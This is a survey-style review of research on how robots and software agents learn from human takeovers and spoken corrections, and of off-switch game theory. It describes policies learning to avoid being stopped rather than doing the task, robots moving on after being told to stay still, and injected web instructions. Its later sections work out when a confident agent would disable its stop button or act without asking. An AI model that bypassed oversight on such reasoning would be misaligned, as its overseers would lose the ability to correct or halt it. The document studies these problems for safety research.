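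When four people supervised two simulated tasks, Q-OIL learned faster than the other methods and needed fewer takeovers. The researchers then used it to improve a two-armed robot, which put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of trials but never succeeded when trained with the same method without the bonus. The robot poured coffee beans successfully in 70% of trials with the bonus and 30% without it, though each rate comes from only ten trials. Soft guidance therefore helps most when corrections are poor, since the advantage mostly disappeared with a flawless simulated supervisor and plain imitation was competitive.

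### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

Q-OIL can check the corrections against a task reward. When the only signal is that someone pressed stop, a policy can learn to avoid being stopped without learning the task. Pronovost and colleagues show this with a simulated lunar lander and a simulated supervisor that stops the craft whenever it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF, which is trained only to avoid stops, learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

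Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by d(s, a), the share of its time it spends taking action a in situation s. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor steps in at that point, then

intervention rate = sum over all s and a of φ(s, a) × d(s, a)

The shares that policies can produce form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. The intervention rate is a weighted sum of these shares, so the policies with the lowest rate correspond to a corner, an edge or a larger face of the polytope.

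Suppose the arm can carry the mug low, carry it high or leave it in the cabinet, and the person stops only high carries. Any mixture of the other two behaviours has an intervention rate of zero, so the stop signal gives no reason to prefer carrying the mug low over never picking it up. The signal would single out the best behaviour only if the person objected to every departure from it.

Something else has to choose a point on the face. Pronovost and colleagues use the policy the robot had before the stops began, which typically comes from imitating demonstrations. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, minimizes

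interventions + ω × difference from the earlier policy

where ω is small, 0.001 for the lander. Avoiding stops comes first, and among the policies that manage it, RIFT favours those that resemble the earlier one. That policy was already trying to land, so RIFT learns to land more gently.

The researchers also tested both methods with unreliable supervisors.

| Simulated supervisor of the lander | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
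|---|---|---|
| Stops promptly | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the moments that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Needlessly stops 90% of good flights | 67% | 91% |
| Needlessly stops 99% of good flights | 59% | 61% |

RIFT doesn't determine whether a particular stop was a mistake. Missed stops weaken the average penalty, but the learner still gets enough signal over many flights. A needless stop does more damage because it also ends the flight early, so the learner gets no data from the rest of it. Real supervisors may be harder to learn from because their errors tend to follow patterns, whereas the errors in these flights were random.

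RIFT also depends on what the earlier policy had learned. It barely improved a policy that was trained only on the stop signal and landed nearly half the time. In another test, where the supervisor objected only to sideways motion, RIFT's remaining failures were crashes into the ground, which the supervisor never tried to prevent.

A falling number of takeovers is therefore weak evidence that a policy is behaving better. The lander that stayed in the air, for example, had learned to avoid stops very well. Pronovost and colleagues measured success separately, with the supervisor switched off. They also found that a learner can learn to avoid stops even when they carry no penalty, if it treats each stop as the end of the task and so loses all later reward. RIFT instead estimates the value of continuing, which is one of several ways to keep interruptions from biasing what an agent learns.

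### Spreading one takeover over predicted situations

Good supervisors create another gap in the data. If they always take over before the robot gets into trouble, the recordings never show what to do when it is in trouble. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap with predictions. Their system shows the supervisor where the robot will be over the next ten steps, about one second, if it repeats its current action. The supervisor takes over if the predicted path leads to a crash or another failure.

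The learner then assumes that the person's action would also have been better than the robot's in the first few predicted situations. In each of them, training raises the probability

P(person's action is better) = S(0.1 × [log π(person's action) − log π(robot's action)])

where π is the probability that the policy gives to an action, and S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With a horizon of four predicted situations, every step of a takeover supplies five comparisons, counting the one for the current situation. The policy also imitates the person in the situations where they really acted.

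With human supervisors in a driving simulator, the method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps. People controlled the car for 29% of the steps, and training took 12 minutes. The next best method reached 46%, with people in control for 49% of the steps. With a simulated expert, the full method succeeded 81% of the time. Success fell to 42% without the predicted situations, and to 36% when the policy copied the expert's action in all of them. The gain came from learning that the expert's action was better than the robot's, without assuming it was the right one.

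Looking further ahead covers more of the situations the robot might get into, but makes it less likely that the person would have acted the same way in them. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that includes both sources of error, and a horizon of four worked best in the driving tests. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) avoids the second source of error by pairing the person's action with the one the robot had planned from the same physical situation.

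Predictive Preference Learning assumes that the person's action is always best, which is hard to reconcile with the *Q-OIL* recordings. If someone grabs the controls by accident, the learner copies the mistake into four situations that never happened. Cai and colleagues worked with five students who had practised until they completed ten runs in a row, so their results don't show how much damage careless takeovers would do.

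### The rare takeover that prevents harm

Giving every takeover a small weight suits data where three to five corrections out of ten are no better than the robot's own action. But Q-OIL gives the same bonus to a takeover that sped up a slow grasp as to one that kept hot coffee away from a child. The bonus also has less influence as takeovers become a smaller share of the recordings. In the eight-person study, about 40,000 steps came from takeovers, so one 20-step rescue would have made up 0.05% of them.

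The usual measure of success would barely reflect this loss. If the arm endangers someone in one carry out of a thousand, a policy that learns nothing from that takeover can still deliver the mug 99.9% of the time. By the earlier calculation, a correction should be weighted by both the chance that it is right and the harm of ignoring it, but none of these methods includes that harm.

None of these studies separately measures what a policy learns from takeovers that prevented harm. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success and human effort, and Pronovost and colleagues report success, reward and intervention rates. The claim that soft weighting reduces what a policy learns from rare, important takeovers is therefore an inference from how the method works, and nobody has yet shown how large the effect is.

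Zhu and colleagues come closest, because they report crashes separately from completed tasks. At a simulated intersection, their method completed the turn in 51% of tests and crashed or left the road in 40%, while HG-DAgger completed it in 52% and crashed or left the road in 45%. The gap in crashes and road departures is only slightly larger than the variation between results, but it shows how two policies with nearly the same success rate can differ in safety. Their grades also record which takeovers came at a critical moment, but the paper doesn't break down the results by grade.

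Researchers could find such takeovers in existing recordings. Wang and Zhou picked out 749 safety-critical ones by looking for small safety margins, unusual vehicle motion or a strong reaction from the driver, and then reviewed them. Researchers could give these more weight in training and test whether the policy repeats the mistakes behind them. But this filter would miss some of the best supervision. *InterScenes* (2026), a collection of recordings from automated driving in cities, includes takeovers made while the car still had plenty of room. If someone steers the mug away from a child early enough, the recording shows no near miss, and the filter would class the takeover as unimportant.

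## How should spoken and written corrections be read?

A takeover records what a person did but not why. If someone steers the mug aside and says "careful, there's a child", the robot has the reason as well. Words can also specify which objects and places a correction applies to and how long it lasts, as in "just this once".

Many spoken corrections are too short to include any of this. For example, someone might say "not there" as the arm lowers the mug onto a table.

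| Possible meaning | Where this mug can go now | What changes on later carries |
|---|---|---|
| Not this spot, this time | Elsewhere on the table | Nothing |
| Not this table | Another surface | Possibly nothing |
| Not this mug | Anywhere but this spot | This mug stays off the spot, but others can go there |
| Not from now on | Anywhere but this spot | No mug goes on the spot |

Under all of these readings, the mug shouldn't go on that spot, so the robot can stop lowering it before working out which reading is right. Which one is right matters when the robot looks for another place, because moving the mug along the same table is wrong only under the second reading. If that reading has a probability of 0.2 and using the wrong table carries a penalty of 4, moving the mug along the table has an expected penalty of 0.8. Asking a question is worthwhile if its penalty is 0.5, because that is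 lower. At a probability of 0.1, the expected penalty of moving the mug falls to 0.4, so the robot should move it without asking.

Speech also raises doubts that a push doesn't. In a noisy kitchen, the robot may hear "not there" as "there", which reverses the meaning. The arm may be above a different part of the table by the time the person finishes speaking. "Perfect, put it right there" may be sarcastic, and an order may be out of date if somebody has since wiped up the spill that prompted it. The speaker could be a visitor talking to someone else, or a voice on television. A printed sign may look like an instruction even though nobody meant it for the robot.

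These doubts rarely justify carrying on, because a needless pause does little harm, as when a robot stops after an unexplained push. They are a much better reason not to store a "from now on" instruction as a rule.

### How long a correction lasts

Robotics researchers have given spoken corrections very different lifetimes. Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, let people talk to a robot arm while steering it with a two-axis joystick. The arm's hand can move in three directions and rotate in three ways, so the system has to translate two numbers into six:

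robot's motion = B × joystick input

B is a matrix that the system recalculates from the scene and the latest instruction. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", the joystick moves the hand towards the book. After "tilt down a little bit", it rotates the hand. Some phrases depend on the scene more than others, so a language model chooses a number α for each phrase, and the system uses

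scene information = α × description of the scene + (1 − α) × a fixed default

"Tilt down a little bit" gets an α of 0 because it means the same thing wherever the objects are, whereas "Not there" depends on their positions and would need a high α.

Each new correction goes on top of a stack, and the person controls how long it lasts by pressing a button to remove it once the robot has dealt with it. The system uses only the top correction, so saying "a bit left" suspends "not there" until the person removes the newer one. Twelve people completed more tasks this way than with a system that accepted only one instruction or with a robot that acted alone. A misheard word does limited harm because the formula produces no motion when the joystick is at rest.

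A robot that moves by itself has no such protection. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for translating a sentence into a change in the planner's cost function, which scores possible motions. The sentence can add a constraint or an intermediate goal. On tasks where the planner had failed, one correction raised success to 81% and two raised it to 93%. Such a constraint applies until something removes it from the cost function.

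*Yell At Your Robot* (2024) makes corrections last even longer. One policy chooses short verbal commands and another turns them into motion. A person can override the commands by speaking, and the corrections later become training data for the policy that chooses them. On three two-armed tasks, the system had a 20% higher success rate than the original policy, with no supervision beyond the spoken corrections. But corrections used as training data don't expire, so the policy can learn to apply a "not there" that someone meant for one carry to later ones.

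### Robots that carry on regardless

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that convert camera images and an instruction into movements. *Hi Robot* (2025) adds a second model, which turns remarks such as "leave the rest" into new commands for the VLA. Without it, the VLA did not react to feedback given during the task.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, tested 13 VLA configurations in simulation. The models succeeded in 95.8% of object-handling tasks when the instruction stayed the same, but in only 1.6% when a new instruction partway through named a different object. When only the destination changed, success ranged from 36.4% to 68.8%. These models therefore follow a correction like "not there, on the shelf" more reliably than one like "not that mug, the blue one".

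Robots that did reach the new goal had often completed the old one first. In one task, the model DM0.5 placed the newly requested object in 4 of 15 runs within 300 steps, and in all 15 within 600. In every run, it placed the original object first. If the person had spoken up because the original object was dangerous to move, reaching the new goal afterward would not have helped.

The arm's position accounts for part of the delay. When Jiang and colleagues restarted two models from positions partway through a task, both reached first for the nearer object in all 40 trials, whichever object the instruction named. When the arm started from a neutral position, DM0.5 reached for the right object every time and the other model did so in 29 trials. *Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the instruction altered the planned motion 10 to 100 times less as the hand neared an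 object than at the start of its approach. Someone watching the arm lower a mug is likely to speak late in the motion, at about the point where a new instruction has less effect.

A robot can keep moving after it is told to stop, even if it was trained on that instruction. *DeRail* (2026) reports a test of a VLA trained on 100 examples that paired the instruction "remain still" with no movement. The VLA received this instruction partway through ten simulated tasks, at five different moments in each. Over the next 100 steps, the robot's hand travelled 41 centimetres on average. In all 50 runs, it ended at least 10 centimetres from where it had been when the instruction was given.

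### Why the words have so little effect

These models have learned to rely mainly on visual input and do not assess whether a correction is noise. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. When the objects in training scenes already suggest the task, a model can do well without learning what the words mean.

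Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, suggest that standard training data is a related cause. It pairs one instruction with a whole demonstration, in which the robot approaches an object, grasps it and moves it. The model learns to use the instruction as a label for the task, and learns little about how a remark should change its movement.

They tested this with failed runs from three general-purpose VLAs. A language model watched each failure and wrote a correction, and the robot tried again from the same starting point. With the correction, 12.8% of the 390 failures became successes. With a reversed correction, which might say "left" where the original said "right", the figure was 11.8%. Retrying with a different random seed succeeded in 28.2% of cases. The reversed corrections are the fairer comparison, because the robot kept the seed it had failed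 with for both the original and the reversed corrections.

A spoken acknowledgement is weak evidence that the robot will act differently. A robot that answers "OK, not there" may still put the mug down in the same place. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026), in *Says Left, Reaches Right*, altered the internal representations behind a robot model's verbal plan. This changed the stated side in 88% of the plans that named one, but redirected none of 35 reaches.

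### Making the words count

One repair exaggerates whatever difference the new instruction makes. The method in *DeRail* asks the policy what it would do under the new instruction and under competing ones, then computes

motion = new motion + weight × (new motion − competing motion)

adding a term for each competing task whose usual path passes near the hand. Suppose the old instruction would move the mug 3 centimetres down, and the new one 2 centimetres down and 1 centimetre sideways. With a weight of 2, the mug moves 3 centimetres sideways and not down at all. In one set of simulated tests, this raised a model's success from 5.8% to 54.6%. It can't help when the policy would make the same movement under both instructions, because the difference is then zero.

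*Causeway* instead steers the policy's internal representation so that the arm returns to a position from which the policy has learned to start the new task. With this method, success rates across three models rose from 3–26% to 47–65%. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which a script opened the gripper and moved the arm back before the policy continued. When the robot had already grasped the wrong object, this raised one model's success rate from 2% to 38% and another's from 8% to 48%. But the released object fell in 49 of 50 trials with each model, so the method would be unsuitable for a robot holding something like hot coffee.

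Better training data also helps. When Park and colleagues added descriptions of the movement in each part of a demonstration, the robots moved in the direction specified by a correction about 84% of the time, compared with 53% for models trained without the descriptions and 50% by chance. But the models still failed when the instruction told them which way to go around a barrier they couldn't see. *RoboThink* (2026) found that an AI agent's feedback about motion made a policy worse if it hadn't been trained to use that feedback, whereas training it to do so raised success from at most 0.42 to at least 0.84.

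A robot can respond to a stop request without relying on the policy that controls its movements. *VITA-E* (2025) runs two models at once, one to control the robot and one to process speech. When someone asks the robot to stop, the speech model interrupts the control model and sends a halt command, so only the speech model has to interpret the request.

### Learning when a correction applies again

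A robot that follows "not there" still has to work out its scope. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, combine a takeover with a spoken reason, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model turns the two into a short program that computes

cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. In this example, it is 1 while the robot is placing the mug, and the correction cost rises as the mug tilts. λ sets how much weight the robot gives to task progress.

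The robot tests the program against the recording. The correction cost should be higher just before the takeover than while the person was in control. If it isn't, the model revises the program. The robot also uses the lowest cost that preceded a takeover as a threshold. When the cost passes that threshold on a later run, the robot compares several possible movements and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

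After eight corrections, a simulated robot placed a mug in a coffee machine in 84% of tests. HG-DAgger, which copies the person's actions without using the reason for them, reached 28% with more corrections. One correction about a steam handle produced a program that prevented collisions in all ten new scenes where the researchers steered the robot towards the handle.

However, one correction often doesn't show where it should apply. A gate for "near this spot" and one for "above this table" could both fit a single takeover, so the choice would depend on the vision-language model's common sense. The method also assumes that the person was right. It sets the threshold low enough to react to every recorded takeover of the same type, so one careless takeover can make the robot too quick to correct itself. If the program keeps failing the test, the robot keeps the last version without checking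 whether the correction was a mistake.

### Checking the reason

A stated reason gives the robot something to check. "Not there, the table's wet" is partly a claim about the table, and the person may be wrong. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, describe an agent that can accept such a claim, reject it, inspect the world or ask the speaker. If π is the probability that the claim is true, the expected losses are

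accepting: (1 − π) × cost of accepting a false claim

rejecting: π × cost of rejecting a true claim

Inspecting is worthwhile when it has a lower expected loss than every other option. In one example, a simulated speaker says a saltshaker is in a particular cabinet. The claim is as likely to be true as false, and wrongly accepting or rejecting it carries a loss of 1, so both options have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and inspecting has a loss of 0.10. The agent therefore opens the cabinet, finds a bottle and a plate but no saltshaker, and rejects the claim.

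For the wet table, let π be 0.3 and use the earlier losses of 1 for yielding needlessly and 10 for ignoring a real correction. The expected loss is 0.7 for accepting and 3 for rejecting. A glance with a loss of 0.1 is better than either, and the arm can hold the mug still while the robot looks.

The agent can skip some checks by using what it knows about where objects are usually found. In 340 new scenarios, an agent that did this made four factual errors. But the tests used simulated speakers in a text-based household. Inspecting a place there always gave a complete and accurate list of its contents, whereas a real camera could miss a thin film of water.

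An agent should also treat facts and wishes differently. If the table turns out to be dry, the person's reason was wrong, but they may still not want the mug there. The robot should report that the table is dry and keep the mug off it until the person answers.

### Interrupting language-model agents

People also interrupt agents that browse the web or use other software for them. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each completed 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. Some interventions corrected errors, such as choosing a location filter before finishing a product search. Others expressed preferences, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, that people had not stated or had not noticed until they saw what the agent was doing. People also took over when a page was awkward for the agent to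 use, which is weak evidence that its plan was wrong.

If someone asks for toothpaste and names a brand only after seeing the agent's choice, the agent should change the order but not conclude that it misread the original request. The meaning of a takeover also varied by person. Some people stepped in briefly and handed control back, while others stepped in late and finished the task themselves. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a person would intervene, and agents using these predictions received 36.8% higher usefulness ratings.

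Following a change is a separate skill. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested web agents using six language models from 2025 or earlier. They interrupted the agents about 60% of the way through a task with an added requirement, a revision or a retraction. When a requirement was added, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, met the final request in about 55% of the 165 tasks, and the weakest did so in about 23%. Agents that adapted successfully mostly did so within ten actions of the interruption.

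| Outcome for Claude Opus 4.5 with added requirements | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Succeeded only with the new message | 70 |
| Succeeded with or without it | 21 |
| Succeeded only without it | 1 |
| Failed either way | 73 |

The new message therefore almost never caused a failure, but in many tasks it was not enough for success. Every message in the test was necessary and correct by design, so an agent never had a good reason to ignore one. The test also didn't include a plain order to stop. Newer models may follow changes better, but a higher score on this test would not show that they could recognise a mistaken or unauthorised message.

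### Whose words count

A web agent reads text from many people who have no authority over it. A product review could contain the sentence "cancel the order and buy this one instead". The agent has to judge the sentence by where it came from, because a real correction from the user could have the same wording.

Developers of language models commonly rank the sources of instructions. The developer's rules come first, followed by those of the business that deploys the agent and then the user's requests. Text in a web page, email or file counts as information, unless someone with authority has told the agent to follow it. If the user says "follow the instructions in this recipe", that authorizes the agent to follow the cooking steps, but not any instructions in the recipe about the user's bank account.

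Ranking who may give the agent orders doesn't establish whether what they say is true. The user can be wrong about which flight is cheaper, and a stranger's review can correctly warn that a product is dangerous. The agent should check the warning and tell the user about it, without treating the reviewer as its user. A confident tone doesn't add authority either. Cheng and colleagues worded the same claims neutrally, doubtfully and authoritatively to separate tone from content.

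When an agent decides how much authority a speaker needs, it should also consider what the order would do. If a visitor wrongly tells a robot to stop lowering a mug, the household loses a few seconds, but obeying a visitor who says to put the mug in a child's hands could cause a burn. Stopping can also do harm, since a web agent that halts halfway through moving files may leave some of them missing. Still, the agent can often pause at a safe point while it finds out who is speaking.

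An agent can also apply an instruction too broadly. Someone who tells it to stop asking about every small purchase has not given it permission to raise the spending limit or turn off the bank's fraud alerts. When the scope is unclear, the agent can read permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly until it can ask. It would then keep the mug off the whole table after being told "not there", and away from the laptop even after being told "put it anywhere".

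## When does an uncertain agent have reason to let itself be stopped?

The agents described so far interpreted interventions after receiving them. An agent that plans ahead can also affect whether an intervention reaches it, for instance by finishing an action before anyone can object or by disabling its stop button. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches the agent off.

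*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent that is trying to do what a person wants would leave its off switch enabled. The model is an assistance game, in which a person and an agent share one objective that only the person knows. The agent is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the agent knows only its possible values and their probabilities. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide.

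| Robot's move | Payoff if the person would allow the action | Payoff if the person would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | U | 0 |

"Act" covers every way of bypassing the person, including disabling the button. Waiting is free.

### Why waiting is never worse with a reliable person

Suppose the person allows the action whenever U is zero or more and stops it whenever U is negative. Waiting then yields U in the first case, as acting would, and 0 in the second, as switching off would. It always matches the better of those two alternatives, so its average payoff can't be lower than that of either one.

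If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. This is true even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, because the person will stop the action in the other 1% of cases. If the robot is certain about U, waiting is only as good as the best alternative.

The proof depends on why the robot stops. Suppose the robot arm is about to carry coffee past a laptop. It assigns probability 0.8 to the carry being worth +10 to the person and 0.2 to it being worth −20. Acting yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A reliable person stops only the harmful carries, which are one in five, so waiting yields 0.8 × 10 = 8. If lightning cut the power to one carry in five at random, waiting would yield only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

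The person and the lightning stop the robot equally often, but only the person's stops depend on U. On average, a random stop gives a result between those of acting and switching off, so it can't beat the better of the two. The same robot can therefore have reason both to protect itself from lightning and to leave its stop button working. If it treats the person as another source of random stops, it loses its reason to leave the button working.

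### How many mistakes will the robot accept?

People make mistakes, so let e be the probability that the person decides wrongly, whether the carry is good or bad. The person now allows a good carry with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

value of waiting = 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

Acting still yields 4, so the robot should wait only if e is below one third. The limit changes with the robot's confidence.

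| Robot's confidence that the carry is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −5 | 5 − 15e | 33% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2e | 4% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

In the top row, acting has a negative value, so the robot would switch itself off if it couldn't wait, and waiting only has to beat 0. In the other rows, the limit falls as confidence rises, because the person has fewer bad carries to catch and more good ones to stop by mistake, so a completely certain robot would not wait for anyone who ever made a mistake.

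Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt that the car should drive there safely. The toddler could hardly recognise a problem with the driving, let alone respond to it well, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They add that the argument concerns limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

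The example is persuasive because readers can see that the car is right about the child. But in the model, the car supplies both its own confidence and the passenger's error rate. If it is wrongly 99.9% confident and wrongly believes that an adult passenger errs 1% of the time, the same calculation leads it to disable the adult's switch. The earlier robot that took repeated downward pushes as proof that the person was unreliable would make this mistake.

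### What uncertainty adds and what errors take away

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot that considers a continuous range of values. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The incentive is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Its slope, π′(U), measures how much more likely the person is to allow a slightly more valuable action, and E averages this over the robot's belief. A "correction" here is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess, which means pressing stop if μ is positive and allowing the action if μ is negative.

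The formula follows from a property of the normal distribution:

E[U × π(U)] = μ × E[π(U)] + σ² × E[π′(U)]

The left side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ² × E[π′(U)] − μ × (1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that the person presses stop. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, so there is nothing to subtract, and the first term on the right side is −|μ| times the probability that the person allows the action.

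The term |μ| × Pr(correction) is what the robot would lose if its best guess were overruled just as often but at random. The other term is what it gains because the person's decisions depend on U. This gain is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person responds sharply to the difference between good and bad actions. If the person always presses stop, the slope of their response is zero, and so is the gain.

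For a noisily rational person, the slope is β × π × (1 − π), where β is the rationality coefficient. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for its inverse.) At β = 0 the slope is zero, and the person's interventions are no more useful to the robot than random ones.

As an example, let μ be 4 and suppose that the person misjudges U by a random amount with standard deviation τ.

| Robot's uncertainty, σ | Person's misjudgement, τ | Gain from the person's knowledge | Loss from being overruled | Incentive to wait |
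|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.35 | 1.44 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.76 | 1.72 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.99 | −0.50 |

The person judges equally well in the top and bottom rows. The robot waits in one case and not the other because its own uncertainty differs.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and this second effect grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Designers therefore can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible. The model assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. With other sources, the robot might disable the button, learn more and then decide for itself.

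### Needless stops and missed ones

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the convenient assumptions that the robot's belief about U is normally distributed and that the person is noisily rational. It allows any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and shows that five numbers then determine the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the person's reliability in each case.

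Separating the two kinds of reliability matters. In the coffee example, let f be the probability that the person stops a good carry and m the probability that they allow a bad one. Waiting yields 8 × (1 − f) − 4m, so it beats acting when

2f + m < 1

A robot that is fairly confident in its plans will still wait for a supervisor who misses 90% of the bad carries, provided they never stop a good one. It will not wait for a supervisor who catches every bad carry but also stops 60% of the good ones. The robot therefore tolerates inattentive supervisors better than overcautious ones, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants supervisors to err on the side of caution.

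The robot should wait only while its confidence is below about 95%, given payoffs of +10 and −20 and the error rates of people supervising the competent robot in the shape-sorting study (9.8% needless interventions and 2.8% missed failures). Above that level, even these fairly careful people make too many errors for waiting to be worthwhile.

Wängberg and colleagues treat a person who errs as a rational person with the opposite objective, so that their model fits standard game theory. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that nobody tries to make things worse for themselves. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic here, because a person who chooses wrongly between two options gets the worse one whatever caused the error. It would matter more if the person could choose among several corrections, some of them nearly right.

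Adding a second agent can change how human error affects deference. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents that can each act or ask a person to choose for them. The agents are unsure which of two games they are playing. In one pair of games, where an agent's best move may depend on what the other agent does, one of the agents becomes more likely to ask for supervision as the person becomes less rational, for some beliefs about the game. A designer therefore can't assume that the error limit for one robot holds for two.

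### A robot that learns before it decides

The original game starts with the robot already uncertain and leaves out how it formed its beliefs. Benavoli and colleagues add this step. The person first sends the robot a set of choices between options, possibly with mistakes in them. The robot estimates the person's values from these choices, then acts, does nothing or waits. The person may also err when deciding whether to press stop.

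| | Robot is certain of the person's values | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Waiting ties with the best alternative | Waiting is best |
| Person sometimes errs | Waiting is never best | Waiting is best if the uncertainty is large enough for the error rate |

The conclusions match those of the original game but apply to uncertainty that a learning method produces. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never waited, but robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they approximated it fairly roughly. The robot arm in Losey and colleagues' experiments kept a single best estimate of θ, so it would have no reason to leave its stop button working for a person who sometimes errs, if it had the choice.

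Benavoli and colleagues also consider what happens when communicating carries a penalty. In the coffee example, waiting for a perfectly reliable person is worth 4 more than acting, so the robot should ask unless the penalty exceeds 4. At 0.98 confidence, the advantage is only 0.4, and the bother of answering could easily outweigh it. A robot that is certain would never ask if there were any penalty, even if the person were perfectly rational. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep the switch shouldn't penalise the robot for communicating.

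A person can also look unreliable without making any mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three researchers, considers someone who has to choose between options they can't rank. One route for the mug might be safer for the laptop and another for the carpet. If the robot insists on an answer, the person may pick one route today and the other tomorrow. The robot will treat the reversal as an error, which weakens its reason to wait. The researchers propose letting people answer that they can't choose, and having the robot learn several sets of values instead of just one.

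### When each side knows something the other doesn't

All these results assume that the person has all the relevant information that the robot has. In practice, the person may know that the coffee is boiling while only the arm's sensors detect that the mug is slipping. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes only this assumption. The person is still perfectly rational, waiting still has no penalty, and the person and the robot still have the same goal.

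In one example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the assistant can see whether the code is old or new, and only the person knows which version of the operating system is running. The four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
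| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person learns nothing about the code from its request. The person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the person can infer from a request that the code is new, and refuses only on version 1.0. The payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the highest the two can reach without talking.

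The best joint plan therefore has the assistant bypass a perfectly rational person half the time. In one case in four, the assistant runs code that the person would have stopped if they had known everything.

The assistant could also say which kind of code it has. The person could then approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average payoff would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by waiting if it can report everything it has observed, or if the person already knows everything relevant that the agent has seen.

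However, giving the person somewhat more information can backfire by making the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running one kind of code without asking. The extra detail helps the person most if they also know which kind of code they are judging, and the assistant can show them this by asking only about the other kind. Allowing the assistant a few more messages can also reduce waiting.

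People may not draw such inferences from being asked. Garber and colleagues also model a person who ignores what the request implies, and find that giving this person more information can make the outcome worse, so an assistant might have reason to keep the person less informed. Garber and colleagues caution that a plan with the highest payoff isn't necessarily desirable, because the payoffs may leave out some of what the person cares about.

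Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how a request that carries too little information can lead to harm. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. The grasp would result in an average loss of 840 for the operator. She can't see the bracket and puts the probability of a hazard at 0.3. Since a grasp without a hazard is worth 430, she values this one at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If she treats a request as routine, she will approve it. Asking would then change nothing and carry a penalty of 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the load is likely to fall.

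If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator will stop the grasp. The robot isn't certain she would mind the damage, but asking is worthwhile if the probability that she would is above 100/840, or about 12%. A robot that asks about everything would teach her to approve without looking. She might also learn about the hazard from the accident itself, after the damage is done.

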